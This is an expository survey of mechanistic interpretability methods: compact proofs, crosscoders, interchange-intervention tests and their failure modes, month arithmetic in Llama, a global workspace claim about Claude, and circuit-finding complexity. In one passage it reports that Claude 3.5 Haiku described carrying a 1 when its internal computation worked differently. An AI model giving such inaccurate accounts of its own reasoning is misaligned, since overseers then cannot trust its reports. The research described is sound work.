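Suppose the network's margin for the right answer is f(y) + g(y, z). When y is 0, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. When y is 1, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 9. If we minimise f and g separately to save time, we get 0 − 1 = −1, because we have combined values that belong to different y. If g hardly depends on z, we can move its average for each y into the first term. The first term is then always 10, the remainder is at least −1, and the bound is 9. This averaging trick, listed in the table, doubles the proved accuracy and adds almost no computing time.

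None of these proofs establishes that the explanation is true. Each proof shows mathematically that a certain calculation never returns more than the real accuracy, whatever the weights, and then runs that calculation on the trained weights. If the explanation is wrong, the calculation still returns a valid lower bound, but probably a useless one. How close the bound is to the real accuracy therefore measures how good the explanation is. Among proofs that approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose scores fit that pattern better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

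The main obstacle is error that has no known structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of the final product is very accurate. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation, but the worst-case errors would then multiply to orders of magnitude more than the real error, making the bound trivial. As a rough illustration, 32 random errors of size 1 typically add up to about 6 but could add up to 32. After three such steps, the typical error has grown about 180-fold and the worst case almost 33,000-fold. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case.

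### Proofs from learned features

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for one kind of model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the need for this manual work. It also describes how Wu and colleagues extended the manual approach to networks that learn group operations, which include modular addition. For these networks, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

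A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. If the features explained the network completely, someone could follow them from layer to layer instead of running the network. The proof has to limit how far the two drift apart:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error in this layer,

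where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 in each layer, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers.

Part of the new error arises because features interact. An MLP neuron that receives two features together doesn't respond with the sum of its responses to each. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total input to a neuron on average. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the other features. In the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron retained 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

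The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model. There is now a general recipe for writing the proofs, but it does not solve the problem of accumulating error that Gross and colleagues identified.

### Checking the explanation, and checking the verifier

Passing intervals through the exclusive-or network was a simple case of abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs. It runs a program on descriptions of many values, such as "between 0.7 and 1", instead of on one value at a time. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) applies ideas from abstract interpretation to explanations of networks. It treats an explanation as a program that operates on readable features, and sets out axioms that a valid explanation must satisfy.

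Palumbo and colleagues apply the axioms to a known explanation of a network for modular arithmetic and to their own analysis of a network that solves small logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten clauses and asks whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to five variables satisfies them all. There are only 32 assignments, so the network is large enough to try every one. The axioms address whether an explanation is right more directly than a bound on outputs does. But Palumbo and colleagues offer evidence that the explanations satisfy the axioms, which is weaker than a proof over a region.

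A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it, and verifiers have had bugs. Elboher and colleagues therefore want verifiers to output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. A counterexample is easy to check, but a verifier that reports there is none has to record its whole argument. In the exclusive-or example, the record would be a small tree with two branches, one for each sign of b − c, each with a short calculation showing that y can't reach 0.5. The verifier Marabou produces such trees, but their size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

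Elboher and colleagues propose to prove the property for a smaller network instead. Suppose one neuron's value lies between 0.2 and 0.3, another's lies between 0.25 and 0.35, and a neuron in the next layer weights them by 1 and 2. Their joint contribution always lies between 0.7 and 1.0, so one can delete both and add that interval to the next neuron's sum. The smaller network's possible outputs then include every output of the original. The full proof establishes this inclusion and shows that the smaller network never gives a forbidden output. The 2025 paper describes the method but does not evaluate it, so how much it shortens proofs was still unknown.

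A checked proof can still use different arithmetic from the running program. Somani's proofs use exact fractions, while the model runs on rounded decimals. He therefore also ran the model on every prompt to look for discrepancies.

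## Why a passed test may not show the claimed structure

A swap test uses the alignment map to translate the network's activations into coordinates that stand for the specification's variables, and then, after the swap, to translate the new coordinates back into activations. If the experimenter may use any one-to-one formula as the map, the map itself can carry out the specified steps, so a perfect score is not evidence that the network carries them out.

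### A map that does the computing

For example, a network might compute the XOR of two bits, p and q, and already have the answer at a layer with two activations. The first activation is 1 if the answer is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the second is a copy of p. Later layers use only the first.

Someone claims that the layer holds a variable V, equal to p, and that the network then computes V XOR q. This is false, since swapping in a different copy of p has no effect on the output. But the following map makes the claim pass:

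| Input pq | Activations | Coordinates under the map |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 10 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 11 | (−1, 1) | (3, 3) |

The experimenter treats the first coordinate as V and swaps it. With base 01 and source 10, the swap gives (2, 1). No ordinary run produces this pair, so the map's designer can choose which activations the pair translates back to. The specification predicts 1 XOR 1 = 0, so the designer picks unused activations that give 0, such as (−1, 5).

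The same method works for all 12 of these mixed pairs, and the score is 100%. But the XOR of V and q comes from a list of 12 choices inside the map. That list could hold any other answers, so 2¹² = 4,096 different sets of predictions could each score perfectly on this one layer.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a map exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

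1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. This is true of all strings of text and of all digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
3. From every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
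5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The fifth assumption is necessary because the map cancels itself out when there is no swap, so it can't correct an ordinary run.

The proof generalises the XOR example, going layer by layer. For activations that can arise before any swap in the current layer, the map gives every state a different value in *each* coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole state, including the input. After a swap, the mixed coordinates determine what the algorithm would output. The map translates each mixture back into unused activations that lead to that output. There are always enough unused activations, because the inputs are countable while the real-valued activations that lead to each output are uncountable.

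The theorem covers only swaps whose values come from actual runs, the kind experimenters use. But the theorem shows only that a map exists. A search might not find that map, and a map found on some inputs might fail on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

### What a search finds in practice

To see how much this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the search for alignment maps with rotations and with more flexible, non-linear maps. They began with a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The variables for the pairs became much harder to find in the third layer with rotations, but non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the choice of map. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still matched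 the specification in over 80% of swaps.

One specification, which has a variable that stores a copy of the first object, scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this specification, since the network's activations seem to contain the object's identity.

They then studied Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification, the task of picking the name of the person who receives something. The specification has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The output is the other person's name.

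The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task, while those with 31 million and 70 million don't. With non-linear maps, the specification perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. The untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They probably match because each swap lets the map move the activations to a state that produces the right name, even if ordinary runs never reach that state.

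The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map, with eight layers, scored close to 100% before and throughout training, so a score of 100% from it is no evidence of learned structure. The score for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end, so it at least depends on what the model has learned.

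### What it takes to rule out such maps

Restricting the search to linear maps blocks the construction in the proof, but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. If the network doesn't, the test will miss variables that are there. The paper's title calls this a dilemma because allowing non-linear maps lets false claims pass the test.

Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, so it isn't safe to assume that networks in general represent causal variables linearly. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the linear maps they usually fit from brain activity to a model's features, which critics have called both too permissive and too restrictive.

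A second option is to require that the map work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy was low. Ordinary held-out sentences had not exposed the problem, so the new inputs have to differ in a way that a memorised map can't handle. This remedy assumes that the network uses the same variable on the new inputs. If it processes unfamiliar names differently, a correct specification will fail too. The remedy is also of little use for the three-bit increment, which has only eight inputs.

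The third option is to penalise complex maps. In the XOR example, the map stores 12 answers. The same construction for 16-bit numbers would need about 4.3 billion entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs, whereas a rotation that finds a real carry needs only one direction per position. But a penalty assumes that networks store variables simply, and someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers had the same argument about probes, the classifiers that read variables from activations. They tried measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never resolved, and they recommend choosing the map case by case.

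*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests three more safeguards: giving each variable a separate group of parts, penalising maps that treat real causal influences as absent, and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem without eliminating it.

### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Even a linear map can create a variable that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that picks "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

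Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another activation is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The model writes "are" if the second activation is above zero. To test the false claim that *gender* determines the verb, we swap values along the direction halfway between the two activations.

1. The base, "the man", gives (−2, −1), and the source, "the woman", gives (2, −1).
2. The difference is (4, 0). Its component along the halfway direction is (2, 2).
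3. Adding this to the base gives (0, 1), and the model writes "are".

The reverse swap gives (0, −3) and "is". Both results match the false claim, so it scores 100% on pairs of different genders. But an ordinary run on "the woman" would refute the claim, because the model outputs "is".

A false claim that correctly predicts the ordinary outputs is harder to catch. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The directions needed to build such features seem to be common. Some models, for example, have a direction that adds a constant to the result of a sum, and a map can connect it to any direction that separates the inputs in the right way.

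*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion, in which the swap activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. The paper's example has three hidden neurons. The first copies the input x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0 but would affect the output if it weren't. The third copies x and passes it to the output. If the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, the input 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1) and the output 1.

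When the source is 3, its activations are (3, 0, 3). Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons adds (1, 1, 0) to the base, which becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output rises to 3. Swapping the third neuron, which actually carries the value, also raises the output to 3.

An evaluator can look for both illusions in three ways:

| Check | Inactive neuron | Gender and verb |
|---|---|---|
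| Swap only the part of the direction that affects the output | No effect, because the second neuron is 0 in both runs | No effect, because both subjects are singular |
| Swap the two activations completely | No effect | No effect |
| See whether the part that affects the output varies in ordinary runs | It never does | It does, between singular and plural |

The first two checks expose both false claims. The third misses the one in the gender example because the model always uses its singular–plural activation. If a direction fails the first check, the remedy is to reject it and search elsewhere. In the three-neuron example, this leads to the third neuron.

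Real results are less clear-cut. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites figures from the 2023 paper on the task of picking the right name. Patching an illusory direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. But patching a direction that the 2023 paper accepts as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. This could happen if other parts of the state have the opposite effect, so a gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an illusion.

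The size of the change doesn't help identify these cases either, because swapping along one direction never moves the activations further than swapping the whole state would. In a reply to the 2023 paper, Wu and colleagues dispute that these cases are always illusions and argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

### States that no input produces

The swap in the three-neuron example created a state that can't arise in an ordinary run, since the second neuron is otherwise always 0. Forbidding such states would also rule out legitimate tests. For example, setting the upper carry to 0 on the input 011 creates an impossible combination, because every number that ends in 11 has that carry.

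A more practical remedy is to take each replacement value from a real run, measure how far the resulting state is from the nearest ordinary state, and report scores for near and distant states separately. If a specification passes only on the distant states, the result may come from parts of the network that are normally inactive.

Extreme values can also make a test useless. Suppose a network's output is tanh(2a + b/2), where a and b normally lie between −1 and 1, and a proposed circuit keeps only a. (The function tanh is steep near 0 and levels off at −1 and 1.)

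| Setting | Full network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| a = 5, b = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a = 0.5, b = −20 | −1.00 | 0.76 |

In the second row, almost any circuit that includes *a* would pass, because the output has levelled off. In the third row, every circuit without *b* would fail, even if *b* hardly matters at its normal values. If all candidates pass or all fail, the evaluator should repeat the test with values from the normal range.

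### Several explanations for one network

The problems so far came from the map or from unusual states, but several explanations can also pass strict tests on ordinary neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could try every candidate explanation. One network, which computes XOR perfectly, has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Its 18 connections have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets.

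They searched in two directions. In the first, they looked for circuits that compute XOR on their own, then for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate such as AND or OR. Many circuits made no errors, and each had several readings that were consistent with the activations. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place.

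There are so many readings because we can choose which activations count as 1. If a neuron in the first layer has a different activation on each of the four inputs, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose, or 14 if both values have to occur. Each choice turns the neuron into a different gate. Three such neurons have 14³ = 2,744 joint readings before the later layers rule any out.

Redundant parts have the same effect on circuits. Hadad and colleagues give an example of six components combined by XOR. By our count, 16 of the 64 subsets of these components give the right output on every input.

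Philosophers of science might not consider this a fault. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the best division depends on whether the goal is to predict, control or understand. Biologists, similarly, study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one.

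This is a good reply when two explanations describe the network at different levels. But Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations that conflict even though they explain the same behaviour and use the same kind of simplification. Specifications A and B for the increment conflict in this way.

If repeating the search from a different starting point or with a different candidate algorithm gives another perfect score, that is a sign of this problem. The evaluator can then look for an intervention for which the remaining candidates give different results, as A and B do when the lower carry changes. If no permitted intervention separates them, the evidence supports the set of candidates but doesn't single one out. That may be enough for someone who only needs to predict or control the network, a possibility Méloux and colleagues discuss.

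### When later layers compensate

A backup can make an important part look unnecessary, as in the network that computes its carry twice. Later layers in language models can also compensate for a missing part by changing what they contribute, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect.

One study measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 prompts that ask a language model to complete a fact. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with everything else held constant. The total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond.

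One would expect removing a layer to lower the score by at least as much as the layer directly adds, because later layers also lose the information it provides. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. For instance, disabling attention layer 18 on one prompt made layer 20 contribute more than before. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. If one of those layers normally adds 10 points, removing it might lower the score by only 3.

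Some of this effect comes from MLPs late in the network rather than from backups. These MLPs usually lower the score of the preferred word, and they lower it less when the attention layer that raised it is missing. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout did not cause the effect.

Compensation shows up as a total effect well below the direct effect. An evaluator can confirm it by comparing what each later layer contributes before and after the removal. To correct for it, the evaluator can remove suspected backups together or hold the later layers at their normal values, though holding them creates another combination of activations that no input produces. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) trained a model to predict what happens when parts of a network fail. Increasing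 the number of pairs it could test from 4 to 56 reduced its average error on untested cases from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

### Controls with a known answer

An evaluator can learn how far to trust a method by first trying it on cases where the correct result is known. Tracr compiles a RASP program into transformer weights, so the location of every variable is known. Interchange intervention training trains a known structure into a network by swapping internal activations between inputs.

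| Control | Expected score | If the score is as expected | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network compiled from the specified program | High | The method can find this structure in a clean network | A low score on a trained network is weak evidence against the specification |
| Network trained to have the specified structure | High | The method can find the structure among learned weights | The training failed or the method misses the structure |
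| Wrong specification, same network | Low | The method can reject this particular error | The map is too flexible, or the tests can't separate the two specifications |
| Right specification, untrained network | Low | The score depends on something the network learned | The map or the search may be doing the work |

Passing the first control doesn't guarantee success on ordinary networks, which may spread a variable over many activations and keep backups. Networks trained to have a particular structure are more realistic, but their training optimises nearly the same score that the test measures, so a high score on the swaps used in training is almost guaranteed. The evaluator should include other swaps and check whether the network has kept a second route to the answer.

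A wrong specification is useful as a control only if its predictions differ from those of the right one on the swaps tested, so the evaluator should calculate in advance how low a score to expect. The controls in the increment study are hard to interpret because their reported scores don't match that calculation.

Testing an untrained network catches the flexible maps that scored 100% on random Pythia models, but it is less likely to catch a parasite feature. A parasite feature needs a direction that reliably changes the output from one sensible answer to another, and a language model probably acquires most such directions through training. A linear map could therefore fail on the untrained model and still find a false variable in the trained one, so the checks on each part of the direction are still necessary.

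Controls can also show which kinds of structure a method misses. Tomaszewski built a network with essential parts, redundant pairs, replaceable parts and pairs that matter mainly in combination, and hid these roles from the model that had to learn them. The model identified the first three kinds but did not reliably identify the fourth. Simpler measures, such as the size of the weights, also found the essential parts, so finding them was not evidence that the model had learned how the parts relate. A better control, shuffling the records of which removal had which result, raised the prediction error from 0.014 to 0.074. The model had therefore learned from the effect of each removal and not just from the overall distribution of effects.

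### When two explanations count as the same

If several explanations pass, some may differ only in wording. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two networks work in the same way before anyone has explained either.

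Nobody can list every implementation, so the method generates some by changing components outside each network's circuit, on the assumption that these changes leave the explanation intact. It then measures how well a linear formula can convert one variant's activations into another's.

Each round makes two comparisons, one starting from each network. A comparison counts 1 if a variant is at least as similar to another variant of its own network as to a variant of the other network, and 0 otherwise. If s is the total over n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

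1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks work in the same way, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If each variant is always closer to its own kind, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. With 30 ones in 20 rounds, s/n is 1.5 and the score is 0.5.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks with known programs. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into a transformer and produced 100 variants of it, with different designs and weights but the same steps. Networks based on the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how different the programs were.

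They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on picking the right name, a task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average congruity was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

An intermediate score is hard to interpret. GPT-2's next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its own procedure for naming parts of speech. That is higher than the average among the four sorting programs, but it may be high only because both sets of activations came from the same model.

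The method also depends on knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If the circuit is one of several that fit, or if later layers compensate for the changes, the variants may not share an explanation. Sun and Toneva prove that similarity of activations characterises equivalence under their definitions, but a practical test compares only a sample of variants on ordinary inputs, so networks that follow specifications A and B, which differ only under intervention, might look equivalent.

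## Applying the methods to large language models

In 2023, Wu and colleagues extended distributed alignment search from small networks to Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They prompted Alpaca to decide whether a price lay between two bounds, and compared it with several causal models that produce the right answer. The causal model they settled on has two true-or-false variables, one for each bound, and outputs "yes" when both are true. Asiaee credits the study with making interchange interventions practical outside small controlled settings. The task's short length helped, because people could list the plausible specifications beforehand.

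Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, don't need a specification. Researchers first train a dictionary of features whose outputs replace those of the network's MLPs. Then, for a single prompt, they compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the largest contributions as arrows.

The faithfulness of these graphs depends on how it is measured. When the dictionary replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model without corrections, the resulting model picked the same next word as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs therefore add back whatever the dictionary missed on each prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but it would do so even if the arrows were misleading. Testing the arrows requires changing a feature in the original network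 and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted.

### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, which suggests that the network moves six steps round the circle from August to February. The alternative specification is that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would with ordinary numbers, and then converts 14 into February.

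The team ran distributed alignment search at the last position of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number of months to add gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points and the score for the answer reached 100%. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

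The perfect score doesn't show what the MLP produces. A state that stands for "February" and a state that stands for "14" both lead to the answer "February", so the two specifications predict the same answer for every swap between questions about months.

Swapping states between tasks tests whether the state holds a sum or only a month. The team put the state from "six months after August" into ordinary sums. If the state held only a month, the model would not be expected to write 14 (6 + 8). In over 60% of cases, it wrote either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never wrote a month. The team suggests that month questions don't require the model to represent hundreds. States from questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. When the team put states from ordinary sums into month questions, the model named the predicted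 month about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention.

The interventions also helped locate errors. When the model wrongly answered a question such as "twenty months after October", it had still computed the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of interventions. In those cases, it made the mistake later, when it converted the sum to a month.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the MLP, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A period of 2 distinguishes odd from even, and a period of 10 gives the last digit.

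The study covers only one model and forward addition with months, weekdays and hours, and it doesn't explain how the model converts the sum. It is still unusually good evidence, because the experimenters found an intervention for which the two specifications predict different results.

### Testing a claim about the whole architecture

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make the much broader claim that, in Anthropic's Claude models, a small set of internal representations supports verbal reports and flexible reasoning, while most processing goes on without it. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences.

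The team finds these representations with a "Jacobian lens". For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations would affect the final layer, and average this over 1,000 prompts and over present and later positions. They then combine the average with the matrix that scores next words to get one direction for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that word at some point.

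To swap two concepts, the experimenters put their directions in a matrix V and compute the coordinates c = V⁺h, where h is the activation vector and V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The new state is

h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. If h has coordinates of 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", the new state has 0.2 and 3. Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Replacing the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to 6, although the prompt names neither animal. Nobody fitted these directions to the predicted answers, so the result is less open to the objection that the search created the variable instead of finding it in the model.

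| Intervention | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the unspoken middle step of a two-step question | 50 prompts | Haiku 4.5 gave the predicted answer 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time |
| Swap one item, such as France for China, under 16 kinds of question | 192 trials | 76 successes, or 101 at double strength |
| Swap a passage's language when the task is to name it or reason from it | 8 passages | Nearly every answer follows the swap |
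| Swap a passage's language when the task is to continue the text or notice a foreign sentence | 8 passages | Little change |

A swap with no effect would score close to zero on the first test, so 70% is substantial. But the sample is small. If each prompt supplied one trial, the 95% intervals run from 39% to 68% for Haiku and from 55% to 82% for the other two models, so the test doesn't establish that the larger models do better. Most failures in the second test involved concepts that were weak in the lens beforehand, especially number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or its representation of them may not match the lens.

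The language swaps are more informative because the hypothesis also predicts which tasks they should not affect. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identifies a Spanish passage as French and names Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appears in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so reading the activations would not have revealed which tasks the swap affects.

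The team also tested whether the lens directions matter more than other representations of the same concept. They measured each unspoken middle step separately, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, and split the result into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it gave the predicted answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values.

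### What outsiders made of it

The swap might instead change the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated several of the tests with his team on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model. The multilingual tests worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. In the two-step questions, swapping the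 answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so success on these questions doesn't show that the model used that step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the tests to models that run their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Concepts that the prompt was meant to evoke scored no better in the lens than matched controls, and asking for them did not change this result.

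Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, see close parallels with the brain but note that recurrent activity is largely absent. They also say that "ignition", the sudden all-or-none entry of information into the workspace, has not yet been fully demonstrated. In the same collection, four researchers who work on AI consciousness and welfare call the case for a global workspace inconclusive.

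The claim is also hard to refute. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will use the workspace, and they suggest defining tasks that don't as "automatic". Under that definition, a task that no swap affects would count as automatic instead of as evidence against the theory. The individual swaps are good tests of particular intermediate steps, but testing the architectural claim requires an independent rule for which tasks the swaps should affect.

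### No specification to start from

For most language model behaviors, nobody can write the equations that the model's internal steps should follow. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy requires an experimenter to propose an algorithm before studying the model, which limits it to tasks that someone can fully specify. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), searches that begin with an algorithm can't discover one the researcher hasn't thought of.

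Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to learn its internal causal structure. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work from Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added had little to do with how it reached the result. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1, but its attribution graph showed one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit.

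In practice, researchers look at the network before they write the hypothesis. This is fine if they then test a prediction that the first look didn't already settle. Feucht and colleagues noticed that layer 18 behaved similarly for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, so they expected states from one task to work in another. That prediction could have been wrong, which made it a much stronger test than scoring the hypothesis again on the swaps that suggested it.

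### The parts are not given either

A specification has to refer to parts of the network, but a language model's neurons are poor candidates because many features can share the same neuron, which is known as superposition.

A layer with two activations can store three features by assigning them directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is on, the state is (1, 0). Measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so a later layer can read all three features correctly. When the first two are on together, each reads only 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as few features are on at the same time.

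A swap meant for one variable can disturb others when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, if three features have directions 120° apart in a plane, moving the state by 1 along the first direction also changes each of the other two readings by −0.5. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the features, but the activations they reconstruct differ from the real ones by some error. If an experimenter swaps a feature and leaves this error unchanged, the error may still contain part of the variable's old value. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, covers further problems, including features that never turn on, duplicate features, and features that change when the autoencoder is trained from a different random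 seed. Because features can change with the seed, an alignment map written for one dictionary may not work for another dictionary of the same network.

A feature that correlates with a readable property of the input may still have limited causal influence. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments on formal languages that found such features.

The Jacobian lens doesn't require a trained dictionary, but it can identify only concepts that have a single word or word piece. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate items. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear with no indication of which belongs to which.

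### Finding a small circuit is computationally hard

A small circuit would give a specification fewer parts to describe. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find such a circuit in a multi-layer perceptron, a network made only of the kind of layers found in a transformer's MLPs.

In one version of the circuit-finding problem, we are given a network, a single input and a limit u, and must find at most u neurons that reproduce the network's output on that input by themselves. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets of neurons. Many versions of the problem are NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as is generally assumed, no algorithm can solve every case of them in polynomial time.

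Several obvious ways out are also closed for many of the queries:

- Using a shallow network doesn't remove the difficulty.
- No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or come as close as desired to the smallest size in percentage terms.
- Allowing an algorithm to be wrong occasionally, or to run for a long time occasionally, doesn't help.

Requiring a circuit to match the network's outputs on every input makes it harder to find. Some queries about whether such a circuit exists are Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and computer scientists believe these problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

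Finding a quasi-minimal circuit, in which at least one neuron is indispensable, remains tractable. If we remove a network's neurons one at a time, in any order, some removal must break the behaviour, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. We can find such a removal by testing the halfway point, keeping the half in which the change from working to broken occurs, and repeating. For 10,000 neurons, this takes about 14 tests. The resulting circuit has one neuron that we know it needs, but may also include thousands of unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues also found queries that are manageable when certain features of the network or circuit stay small, and others that we can convert into well-studied problems with good practical solvers.

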